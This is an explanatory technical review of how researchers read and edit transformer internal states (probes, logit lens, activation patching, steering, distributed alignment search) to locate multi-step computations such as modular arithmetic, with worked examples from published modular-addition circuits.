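# Can a multi-step computation in a transformer be read or steered at one layer, and at what depth should one intervene?

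## Layers, token positions and the ways to read or change them

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to a set of internal vectors, and the model predicts the next piece of text from the vectors after the last layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, read these vectors to learn what a model has computed so far, or overwrite them to change its answer. They usually do this at one chosen place. This is a natural approach when the model only has to recall a fact, but it is less clear that it can work for a calculation with several steps, such as squaring a number and taking a remainder. The square might appear at one depth and the remainder at another, or the model might reach the answer without computing the square.

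Most experiments on this question use open models with about 1 to 20 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), because experimenters need access to those parameters. These models are much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, and stronger models may do arithmetic differently.

### The grid

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens*, which describes a browser tool for looking inside such models. Each token becomes a vector of some thousands of numbers, and the layers then revise that vector one after another. With the layers along one axis and the token positions along the other, the whole computation forms a grid with one vector in each cell. Researchers call the running vector at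 a token position the residual stream. Its update rule is

h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l),

where h_l is the state that enters layer l and f_l is what the layer adds. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, split f_l into two parts that run in order. An attention block computes a_l from h_l, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) computes m_l from h_l + a_l, so that f_l(h_l) = a_l + m_l. Applying the rule over and over gives h_L = h_0 + Σ(a_l + m_l) for a model with L layers. The final state is the original token vector plus everything that every layer has written, and an early contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer writes something that cancels it.

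Attention gives each position a weighted average of information from itself and other positions, with weights that depend on the states. The MLP applies one nonlinear function, W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, to each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention. In the question "what month is six months after August?", the tokens "six" and "August" are in different columns of the grid, and no MLP can add them until attention has brought information about both into one column.

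The models discussed here are "decoder-only" transformers, in which each position can use information from earlier positions but not later ones. A change at layer l and position t can thus affect only the layers above l, at position t and later positions. If a researcher inserts information above the layers that would have used it, those layers can't use it in that pass. The information can reach them only through the model's output. An output matrix W_U (the "unembedding") turns the last state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to produce a token, and a new pass starts with that token in the input.

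### Arithmetic in several steps

Modular arithmetic starts again from zero on reaching a fixed number, the modulus. On a 24-hour clock, for example, five hours after 22:00 is 03:00, because 22 + 5 = 27 and 27 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 24. This is written 27 mod 24 = 3. Months have modulus 12. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama 3.1 8B on clock and calendar questions such as "six months after August". The answer is February, the second month, because 6 + 8 = 14 and 14 mod 12 = 2.

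Done this way, the calculation has two steps, and 14 is an intermediate value, a quantity that appears in neither the question nor the answer. An algorithm is multi-step when at least one of its steps needs the result of an earlier one. Whether a computation is multi-step therefore depends on the algorithm, not the question. A model could instead memorise all 144 combinations of a starting month and an offset from one to twelve, or move August six places round a ring of twelve months, without ever producing a 14. One therefore needs some reason to think that the model computes an intermediate value before looking for the layer that holds it.

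If a transformer carries out several steps in one forward pass, its architecture limits where those steps can happen. Csordás and his co-authors argue that a transformer has no loop within a pass, so a step can use an earlier result only if an earlier component has already written it. We would therefore expect later steps to happen in later layers, but experiments have to test whether real models work this way.

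### What counts as one place

An intervention site is the place where a researcher reads or changes activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. A site has up to four coordinates: the layer, the token position, the component (the residual stream, an attention head's output or an MLP's output) and, if needed, a subspace, meaning only some of the directions in the activation vector. The read site, where a researcher extracts information, can differ from the write site, where they insert new information.

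Sites vary greatly in extent. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) changed selected MLP neurons across ten layers of Llama 3 8B at once, from layer 15 to layer 24. (The title of their paper, *Modular Arithmetic*, refers to separate groups of neurons for separate digits, not to remainders.) While the model worked on 347 + 231, they gave its "units digit" neurons the values those neurons take for 261 + 512. The answer changed from 578 to 573, taking only its last digit from the other sum. Across 200 such pairs, the units digit switched as intended 51% of the time.

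The difference between "one layer" and "one site" matters for the question of depth. Suppose a researcher takes two prompts of equal length and copies the states at every position of layer 10 from the first run into the second. The layers above then receive nothing that depends on the second prompt, so the output must exactly match that of the first run. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves this for any layer. Copying a whole layer therefore succeeds at any depth, and its success doesn't show where a computation happens.

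Copying a single position carries no such guarantee, because the output still depends on the other positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared two movie reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying either word alone at layer 2 moved the model's verdict about half as far as copying the whole layer. In Pythia-410m, another small model, copying both words had 120.3% of the effect of replacing the whole input at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15, so a mixture of two runs can evidently push the output further than either run would alone.

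Layer numbers also need care, because authors count differently. In the notation of Csordás and his co-authors, h_18 is the state before layer 18, counting from 0. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), h_18 is the state after layer 18, counting from 1. Both are the state after eighteen layers have run, but "layer 18" refers to a different block in each. A third convention counts layers from 0 and uses "the state at layer 18" for the output of that block, which is the state after nineteen layers. Tsatsos (2026) uses this convention in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* and warns that the widely used Hugging Face software numbers states differently. It returns a list of states whose entry 0 is the token embedding, so the state at layer 18 is entry 19, and the last entry has already gone through a final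 rescaling.

The recording point can fall inside a layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, takes one reading before a layer's attention block and another before its MLP. Feucht and her co-authors record after each of the two blocks, and their findings before and after a single MLP differ sharply. Two papers that appear to disagree by one layer may therefore be consistent.

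### Reading: probes and the logit lens

A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's internal vectors. The researcher runs the network on many inputs for which the quantity y is known, saves the vector h at one site each time, and fits a predictor, typically a linear one, ŷ = g(Wh + b), while keeping the network fixed. Here g is the identity when y is a number and a function that produces probabilities when y is a category. The researcher then measures how well the probe predicts y on new inputs. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of how readable y is at each depth.

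High probe accuracy shows that the information is present at the site, but not that the model uses it. Later layers may not use the information the probe reads, and a flexible enough probe may compute the quantity itself. Barez and colleagues describe one check, the control task, in which the experimenter trains the same probe on random labels. If the probe learns those nearly as well, its success on the real labels means little.

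For arithmetic, the second worry applies even to linear probes, because a sum is a linear function of its operands. If a site encodes 6 and 8 linearly, a linear probe can output 14 there even if the network has never added them. A readable intermediate value is therefore weaker evidence for a multi-step algorithm than it looks, at least when the step is an addition.

Experiments also show a gap between the information present in a model's states and the information it uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the object tokens, yet replacing those tokens' states had no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the states changed the answer, even though probes recovered little. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not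 Causality*, similarly report that the features in a language model most closely aligned with a truthfulness probe need not be the ones that drive behaviour. So a probe score, whether high or low, does not establish whether the states at a site affect the model's output.

The logit lens applies the model's own output matrix to a middle layer, logits_l = W_U h_l (usually after the final normalisation), and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It needs no training. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes the method as assuming that the remaining layers contribute nothing. The results are easy to read, and one can watch an answer rise in rank from layer to layer. But a middle layer may store information in a form the output matrix was not trained to decode, so a value can be present and causally important without appearing among the top tokens.

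Later variants try to fix this. The tuned lens fits a correction for each layer so that the reading matches the model's final prediction. According to Barez and colleagues, it skips over intermediate computation more than the plain lens does, which makes it a poor choice for finding an intermediate result such as the 14 on the way to February. They also describe the Jacobian lens, which uses the average effect of small changes at a layer on the final states. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens's readings were most informative between roughly 38% and 92% of the model's depth. All three lenses are observational and don't test whether the model depends on what they display.

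### Writing: patching, steering and learned subspaces

Activation patching does test this, using three runs. The first processes a source prompt, such as one about the location of the Eiffel Tower, and saves the activations. The second processes a base prompt about the Colosseum, which the model completes with "Rome". The third repeats the base prompt but replaces the activation at one site with the saved one. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, copying the state of the token "Tower" at layer 20 changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", although the logit lens at that site ranks "France" first and "Paris" third.

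Copying an activation from a correct run into an incorrect one tests whether a site is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). If a component produces the answer only when two inputs, A and B, are both right, restoring A alone in an incorrect run does not restore the answer, since B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in a correct run breaks it. An experimenter who ran only the first test would conclude that A plays no part.

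Heimersheim and Nanda note that a patch at layer N carries the results of all the earlier computation that fed into that state. Copying the last position's state near the top of the network may therefore copy a finished answer, in which case the patch's success shows where the answer is, not where the model computed it. They also note that patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre locates information about the landmark, while swapping an English prompt for an Italian one locates information about the language. Researchers disagree about what a successful patch shows about a whole computation.

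Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activation h, giving h̃ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers often compute v as the mean state on prompts that show a behaviour minus the mean state on prompts that do not, but they can also use a probe's weight vector. If the output shifts as intended, the direction has a causal influence on it, but this does not fully explain the behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector can act on several features at once or through pathways the model does not normally use, and that a direction that works on one set of prompts may fail on another.

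Patching a whole state is too coarse when one vector holds several quantities. The last position of a month question may carry the starting month and the offset together, and a researcher who wants to change only the month has to find the part of the vector that encodes it. This part need not coincide with any set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "P and Q". Its weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so that each neuron holds a blend:

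- H₁ = 0.94P − 0.34Q and H₂ = 0.34P + 0.94Q, and the network answers "true" if H₁ + H₂ exceeds 1.8.
- Take the base input P = 0, Q = 1, and copy H₁ from a run with P = Q = 1. If H₁ stood for P, the answer should now be "true". But H₁ becomes 0.60, H₂ is still 0.94, and the total of 1.54 gives "false".
- Rotate the pair back by 20 degrees, swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, and the answer is "true", as it should be.

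Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from data. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis. The researcher first writes down a hypothesised algorithm and picks one of its variables, for example the starting month. DAS then looks for a matrix R with k orthonormal columns, which span the subspace, and patches with

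h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o).

Here h_o is the state in the original run and h_c is the state in the run that supplies the new value. The product Rᵀh gives the k coordinates of a state inside the subspace. The formula replaces the original run's coordinates with the other run's and leaves the part of the state orthogonal to the subspace unchanged. Training adjusts R by gradient descent, with the network frozen, until the patched model gives the output that the algorithm predicts. In an example from Feucht and colleagues, the original run computes two months after April and the other computes six months after October. Patching only the starting month should produce two months after October, which is December, an answer neither run would give unpatched.

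The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches on fresh examples for which the model gives the predicted output. An IIA of 100% means that, on the tested inputs, the subspace behaves as the variable in the algorithm would.

DAS has a weakness because it optimises for effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how a learned subspace can combine a part of the state that varies with the input but doesn't influence the output with a part that can influence the output but is normally inactive. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example. Let the state change by Δ = (1, 0) between two runs, and let the output respond only to the second coordinate, w = (0, 1). Copying the whole state has an effect of w·Δ = 0. Copying only the component along the diagonal d = (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of (w·d)(Δ·d) = ½, because it changes the second coordinate,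 which did not differ between the runs. The excess can be large in practice. At the last state before the output in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying along one direction learned by DAS moved the movie-review verdict about three times as far as copying the whole state did. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore use the effect of copying the whole state at the same site as the baseline for any learned subspace, and a high IIA reported without that comparison deserves some suspicion.

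## What it means for one site to be enough

The square of 842 is 708,964, and dividing this by 910 leaves a remainder of 74, because 708,964 = 779 × 910 + 74. Suppose a model gives this answer, and a researcher concludes that one site in the model is enough for the computation. The conclusion could mean any of four things:

- A probe can recover the inputs, 842 and 910, from the state at the site.
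- A probe can recover the answer, 74, from that state.
- A researcher can set the answer at the site, for example by making the model output 75.
- A researcher can change an intermediate value at the site, for example from 708,964 to 708,965, and the model's later layers then work out the new remainder, 75.

Setting the answer and changing the square both produce 75 here, but only changing the square tests whether the model carries out the second step, because setting the answer leaves the model nothing to divide. Changing the square also requires the model to have computed it, which it may not do. Since 842 is 68 less than 910, 842² leaves the same remainder when divided by 910 as 68² = 4,624, which is 5 × 910 + 74. A model that used this shortcut would contain no 708,964 to change, even if the other three claims were true of it.

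### What the architecture guarantees

Without limits on the probe or the edit, all four claims come close to holding for any transformer. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts almost surely lead to different final states at the last position. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, randomly drawn starting parameters and ordinary gradient-descent training. Because the states at any layer determine the final one, the full set of states at each layer must also differ between the prompts. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts with the same state. They also recovered exact prompts from the states at all positions of one layer by trying candidate tokens one position at a time. Recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they give no efficient method.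 *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats the computation needed for the search, rather than missing information, as the obstacle.

A flexible enough probe can do the arithmetic itself, so it could output 74 from a layer where the model has not begun to square anything. The only firm limit on what it can read is token order. If 910 follows 842 in the prompt, the states at 842's position contain no information about 910.

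A researcher can always set the answer by copying a whole layer, because of the way layers feed into each other. Let H_l stand for the states at all positions after l layers. In the formal definition that Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, use, each layer turns one such list of states into the next, H_{l+1} = F_{l+1}(H_l), and the model computes its output scores from the last position of the final list. Chaining the layers above l gives

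output = W_U · last(F_L(… F_{l+1}(H_l))) = G_l(H_l).

Apart from H_l, the function G_l depends only on the weights, the position numbers and the attention mask. Two prompts of equal length share all of these. If a researcher replaces H_l at any layer, from the first to the last, with the states from the same question about 843, the output is exactly what the model would have given for 843. For a model that calculates correctly, this is 849, since 843² = 710,649 = 780 × 910 + 849.

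Tanyel and Ayvaz call a site a complete cut if copying it guarantees that the output transfers. The two kinds they count are all positions of one layer and the last position after the final layer. Copying the last position alone guarantees the transfer only after the last attention block, because before that, attention can still bring in states from the question about 842.

A researcher can write any vector, not only a state copied from another run. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that a block of the form x + f(LN(x)) can produce every possible output vector y. Here f is any continuous function and LN is the normalisation step found in nearly all current transformers. Normalisation keeps the input to f within a fixed distance of zero, so the output of f is bounded too. Reaching y requires an x with x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side, as a function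 of x, maps a large enough ball into itself, so such an x exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

This result applies block by block to the last position, because changes there do not affect earlier positions. So for any final state, and therefore any answer the output matrix can express, some vector at the last position leads to it from each depth. The theorem does not show how to find this vector, which may be very different from the states that text produces.

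Changing an intermediate value seems more demanding, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for it. DAS rotates the state before looking for variables. If it could use any invertible map instead of a rotation, it could match any algorithm to any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. These include that each layer preserves the input and that some state at each layer produces each output.

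Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. Each test sentence introduced two people and ended with one giving something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. With an invertible neural network as the map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random parameters. In a small network trained on a different task, linear maps worked much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, but this difference vanished with non-linear maps. The layer where a variable seems to be can therefore depend on the kind of map a researcher allows. However, the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that a map fitted to some examples will work on new ones.

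### Limits that give the question content

There is always some site where one can set the answer, so the question is interesting only under constraints. The model has to stay frozen, because further training could adapt its later layers to use whatever the researcher writes there. The edit should change only a small subspace, and one rule should cover all inputs. A researcher could search for a separate vector for each of the 910 possible remainders, but the result would be a lookup table. Dhanraj and Eliasmith, who write a symbolic solver's answer into a model at one layer, need a general rule that turns any answer into a suitable vector.

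Within such limits, a single position can be enough well before the final attention layer. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, studied how Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, adds three numbers. They replaced each position's state after the first fifteen layers with an average over prompts that had the same token at that position but different numbers elsewhere, so no position carried information about the others. In layers 15 and 16 (counting from 0), only the last position could attend to the rest of the prompt. In later layers, it could attend only to itself and the start-of-text marker. This restricted model still correctly answered 99.5% of the questions the full model got right.

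So by the end of layer 16, the last position holds all the information about the three numbers that the restricted model needs to determine the answer, but the logit lens doesn't show the answer clearly until around layer 24.

The result depends heavily on the wording. When the researchers phrased a sum of two numbers as a story about cookies, the restricted model correctly answered only 0.5% of the questions that the full model got right. For a short Python program, the figure was 0.1%. Results from the mathematical model Llemma-7B also suggest caution. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) tested it on single-digit sums, skipping attention in every layer from a chosen depth upwards. Accuracy fell to chance at every depth they tried. The results may differ because skipping attention also cuts the link to the start marker, and Mamidanna and colleagues found that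 removing this link alone severely impaired performance.

*All for One* covers only models that give each number its own token. Qwen and Gemma models split numbers into digits, so 849 takes three tokens, and the architectural guarantee covers only the next token. If a researcher copies all the states after layer 10 from the question about 843 into a run on the question about 842, the model will produce "8", as it would for 843. To produce the next digit, the model runs a new pass at a new position. In the first ten layers, this position attends to states from the question about 842, so even copying a whole layer doesn't guarantee that the remaining digits will be "49".

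According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), almost all work in mechanistic interpretability deals with single-token outputs. For longer answers, the paper distinguishes between measuring a patch's effect on each token and measuring its effect on the probability of the whole sequence. *Future Lens* (2023) investigated how much a single hidden state encodes about several future tokens, which bears on whether intervening at one site can determine a long answer.

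### Edits before, between and after the two steps

Consider a model that really does compute the square and then the remainder, each from the result of the step before. The available edits change as the computation proceeds:

| When the researcher edits | Change 842 to 843 | Change 708,964 to 708,965 | Change 74 to 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the squaring | Answer 849 | No square yet | No remainder yet |
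| Between the two steps | Answer stays 74 | Answer 75 | No remainder yet |
| After the remainder | Answer stays 74 | Answer stays 74 | Answer 75 |

The modulus stays editable until the model takes the remainder. Changing 910 to 911 before then gives 206.

The stage at which a researcher intervenes also affects which answers the model can be made to give. No change to the number 842 can make this model answer 75, because no square leaves a remainder of 75 on division by 910. Since 910 is a multiple of 7, any number that leaves 75 on division by 910 leaves 5 on division by 7, and squares leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4. Only 168 of the 910 possible remainders come from squares. Editing the square itself, between the two steps, can produce all 910, at least in a model with a general method of division, which can divide 708,965 as easily as 708,964. A model that had only memorised the remainders of squares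 would probably fail on 708,965, so this edit is a good test of the second step.

Real models show the same loss of influence with depth. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the state of "Italy" with that of "France" in a question about Italy's capital. The model answered "Paris" when they did this in the lower layers, but still answered "Rome" when they did it in roughly the top third, presumably because it had already used the information about the country.

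A researcher can test what a patch carries over by using two questions whose second steps differ. Suppose the target question is 842² mod 910, whose answer is 74, and the researcher copies in a state from a run on 843² mod 911, whose answer is 69. If the copy carries only the square, the model still applies the target's modulus and outputs 849. It outputs 69 if the copy carries the finished answer and 74 if the copy has no effect. A copy that carries only the number 843 would also give 849, so to separate that case from the square, the researcher can copy from a run on 843³ instead. The output is then still 849 if the copy carries the number, but 447 if it carries the cube.

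Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, ran an experiment of this type on Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. Each prompt contained a table pairing languages with symbols, such as Japanese with K, followed by a short passage. The model had to identify the passage's language and look up its symbol. Mazaheri copied the states of the last twelve positions from another run with a different language and table. If the copied states carried only the language, the model should look up the other run's language in its own table and produce a symbol that appeared nowhere in the other prompt.

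Patches up to layer 33 had no such effect, probably because later layers recomputed the language from the unchanged passage. At layer 36 the model chose the predicted symbol 11 percentage points more often than the average of the other wrong symbols, and from layer 39 to layer 45 the gap was 23 to 40 points. With patches at layer 48, accuracy on the original question fell from 92% to 19%. Mazaheri takes this as a sign that such late patches replace the whole remaining computation, and considers only layers 36 to 42 interpretable. Copying one position instead of twelve shifted the scores towards the predicted symbol but did not measurably change the model's choice. Patching one layer was therefore enough to change an intermediate value some of the time, provided that more than one position was copied.

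An intermediate value may also be stored at a position other than the last. Merrill and Sabharwal design a seven-layer transformer that divides whole numbers. By the fifth layer, each position holds the remainder of its own position number, and the sixth layer copies the remainder of a number a from position a to any position that needs it. With a modulus of 12, position 14 holds a 2. Changing that stored remainder before the sixth layer requires editing position 14, wherever the answer will later appear. The design works only for numbers no larger than the position where the remainder is needed, so 708,964 would require a prompt of more than 700,000 tokens.

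### Two reasons to write at several sites

A researcher might write values at several depths for two reasons. One is to repeat the same answer so that later layers do not override it, for example by writing 75 at the last position of layers 20, 21 and 22. The other is to supply a different intermediate value at each stage, for example 710,649 where the model stores the square and 849 where it stores the remainder. If the 849 takes effect, the 710,649 is redundant unless something besides the final answer depends on the square, for example if the model also has to state it. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by swapping the written values between depths. Repeated copies of an answer are interchangeable, apart from differences in how each layer encodes them, but writing the square in place of the remainder should ruin the result.

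In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) compared editing at one word with editing at every word. They changed a few units in an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word, to make it predict a plural verb instead of a singular one, or the reverse. An edit at the subject of the sentence succeeded 88.8% of the time. Making one fixed edit at every word succeeded 99.3% of the time, but it disturbed the model's predictions more than twice as much.

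*Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl, 2026) compares edits at one layer of Qwen3-8B with edits across two or four neighbouring layers. One aim was to make the model classify Amsterdam as a country while still placing it in the Netherlands. With DAS, the average of the two success rates rose from 0.584 at the best single layer to 0.660 across four layers, using the same total number of dimensions.

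Every layer in the window carried the same variable, the type of the entity, so this result doesn't show that the computation needs several stages. Repeating the edit across layers also didn't make it more forceful. The rate at which the classification changed fell from 0.589 to 0.548, while the rate at which other facts survived rose from 0.579 to 0.772. The best window was also higher in the network, at layers 24 to 27 rather than layer 17, so some of the gain may come from depth.

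Neither reason covers parallel computation. To compute 842² mod 910, a model could find the remainders mod 26 and mod 35 separately, which are 22 and 4, and combine them into 74. This works because 910 = 26 × 35 and the two factors share no divisor other than 1. For 843², the remainders are 17 and 9, which combine into 849. Changing only the 22 to 17 gives 459, which is wrong for both questions. Getting 849 requires writing both 17 and 9, but both writes can happen at the same layer. So failing to set the answer by editing one position isn't evidence that the edit has to span several layers.

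*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports results from restoring one position at a time in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. When the model had to predict the result for one row of a multiplication table, restoring one position out of 265 recovered the whole effect. When it had to predict 64 rows at once, none of the 328 positions recovered more than a little on its own. The measure was an average over all 64 predictions, and a single position was unlikely to restore them all.

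When a model holds copies of a value at several positions, whether to change them all depends on how the model uses each one. If it takes the square from two positions, changing only one copy to 710,649 leaves a conflict, and writing the same number at the other position in the same layer would remove it. But copies can have different roles. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how models keep track of characters in a story by storing a label, such as "first character", in two places. One copy sits beside the information the model will need later and acts as an address. The other sits at a later token and acts as a pointer, and attention fetches the information when the two match. On this account, changing only the pointer makes the model fetch something else. If a researcher changes both copies to the same unused label, they still match, and the model should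 fetch the same information as it would have without the change.

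## Modular addition in small networks and in a hand-built transformer

A transformer can carry out a calculation with several steps in a single layer. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, then worked out from its weights and activations how it does so. The input has three tokens (a, b and an equals sign), and the network gives its answer at the equals sign. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

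The network first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay called grokking. The general method had begun to form around pass 1,400, so for much of its training the network contained both the memorised answers and a partly developed general method.

### Addition as rotation

The trained network places each number on a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores this point as its two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding b means rotating the point by a further wb, which the addition formulas do with products:

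cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network then gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the remainder of a + b.

Take p = 7, k = 1 and the sum 5 + 4. The number 5 sits at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 at (−0.90, −0.43). The first formula gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) belongs to the number 2, which is the right answer, and the scores confirm it:

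| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

As with the ring of twelve months, the network never produces a 9 and then reduces it to 2, because 9 and 2 are the same point on the circle. The algorithm still has several steps, but they differ from the textbook steps.

With a modulus of 113, one circle separates the candidates poorly. A candidate eight places from the right answer scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network of Nanda and colleagues adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

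### Several steps inside one layer

The embedding matrix puts a and b on their circles before the layer begins. Attention then brings information about both numbers to the equals sign. An attention head multiplies what it copies from a token by a weight. In two of the four heads, these weights vary as sines and cosines of a and b, so the heads' output contains products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). The other two heads mainly strengthen the embeddings. The MLP completes the sum, and ten directions in its 512 activations, two for each frequency, carry cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). The output matrices multiply these by cos(wc) and sin(wc) for every candidate answer c and add the results.

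Nanda and colleagues tested this account with ablations, which remove parts of a network's activity to measure their effect. They used a Fourier transform to split the output scores into waves in a and b. Removing any one of the five frequencies significantly raised the loss, the error that training minimises. Removing all the other waves reduced the loss by 70%, presumably because they were left over from memorisation. In the MLP, keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, while removing only those ten raised it from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give.

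The MLP activations at the equals sign therefore hold practically everything the network uses to choose its answer. A search that compared only whole layers would miss this site, because the network has only one layer. Replacing the point for a + b there with the point for another sum should change the answer, if the edit covers all five circles. If it changed only one, the scores from the other four would still be highest for the old answer. This edit also can't separate an intermediate value from the answer, because the point for a + b already encodes the answer, and the network only has to compare it with the candidates.

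### The "pizza" alternative

Other networks appear to compute the same answer differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the method above the "clock" and describe a second algorithm, the "pizza", which they found in one-layer transformers whose attention weights were all equal. Such attention can only add the two embeddings, not multiply them. The result is the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle, which lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza.

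For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.70), at the angle 4.5w. Doubling that angle gives 9w, the angle of the answer. The MLP can approximately double an angle using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Here, that gives a first coordinate of 0.56 − 0.70 = −0.14, and the same operation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives a second coordinate of 0.79. The point (−0.14, 0.79) lies in nearly the same direction as the point for 2, so 2 again gets the highest score.

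The scores now take the form |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)). The extra factor shrinks when a and b are far apart on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 have different sums, but each pair has its midpoint at the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish them. Using several circles makes up for this, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The equal-attention network answered 32.8% of questions correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three. A network with ordinary attention answered 100% correctly with three.

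Researchers disagree about whether the clock and the pizza are really two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in hundreds of networks and in the original clock and pizza models. Both types showed the same disc of midpoints, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a frequency. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

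If the pizza account is right, the MLP does most of the multiplying, rather than attention. A researcher editing the state between attention and the MLP would then need to write a midpoint, at half the angle for a + b and with a length that depends on a − b, instead of the point for a + b that the clock account calls for. The two accounts agree about the state after the MLP, so it is safer to edit there.

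### More numbers and more layers

Longer sums do not necessarily need more layers either. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) proved that a network with one hidden layer of 2^(2k−2) · (p−1) neurons can add k numbers modulo a prime p with the best possible margin, which is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Each neuron computes one cosine per input, all at the same frequency, then adds them and raises the sum to the kth power. Adding four numbers modulo 47 takes 2,944 neurons by this formula, and a trained network of that size matched the theory.

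None of these neurons holds a subtotal such as a₁ + a₂, so there is no chain of partial results to read or change. The network in the proof gets wider instead of deeper, with four times as many neurons for each extra input. Language models do not use kth powers in their neurons, but Li and colleagues saw similar cosine patterns in the attention matrices of one-layer transformers. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) also keeps depth fixed, training four-layer transformers on sums with various numbers of terms.

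A network with more layers than it needs may spread the steps across them. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained networks with one to four layers. In the first layer, the inputs to the neurons were close to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), with a and b still in separate terms. In transformers with more layers, terms in a + b appeared after the first layer but before the output. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues likewise saw the disc of midpoints turn into a circle of answers from the second layer onwards, though in some networks the disc persisted longer. So the same calculation can finish at different depths in networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

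McCracken and colleagues interpret the frequencies as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which combines 842² mod 26 and 842² mod 35 into 842² mod 910. With a modulus of 66, for example, frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so its circle shows only the remainder mod 6. Most frequencies do not match a divisor exactly, but each still narrows down the answer. The number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. An edit has to change enough of them to outweigh the rest.

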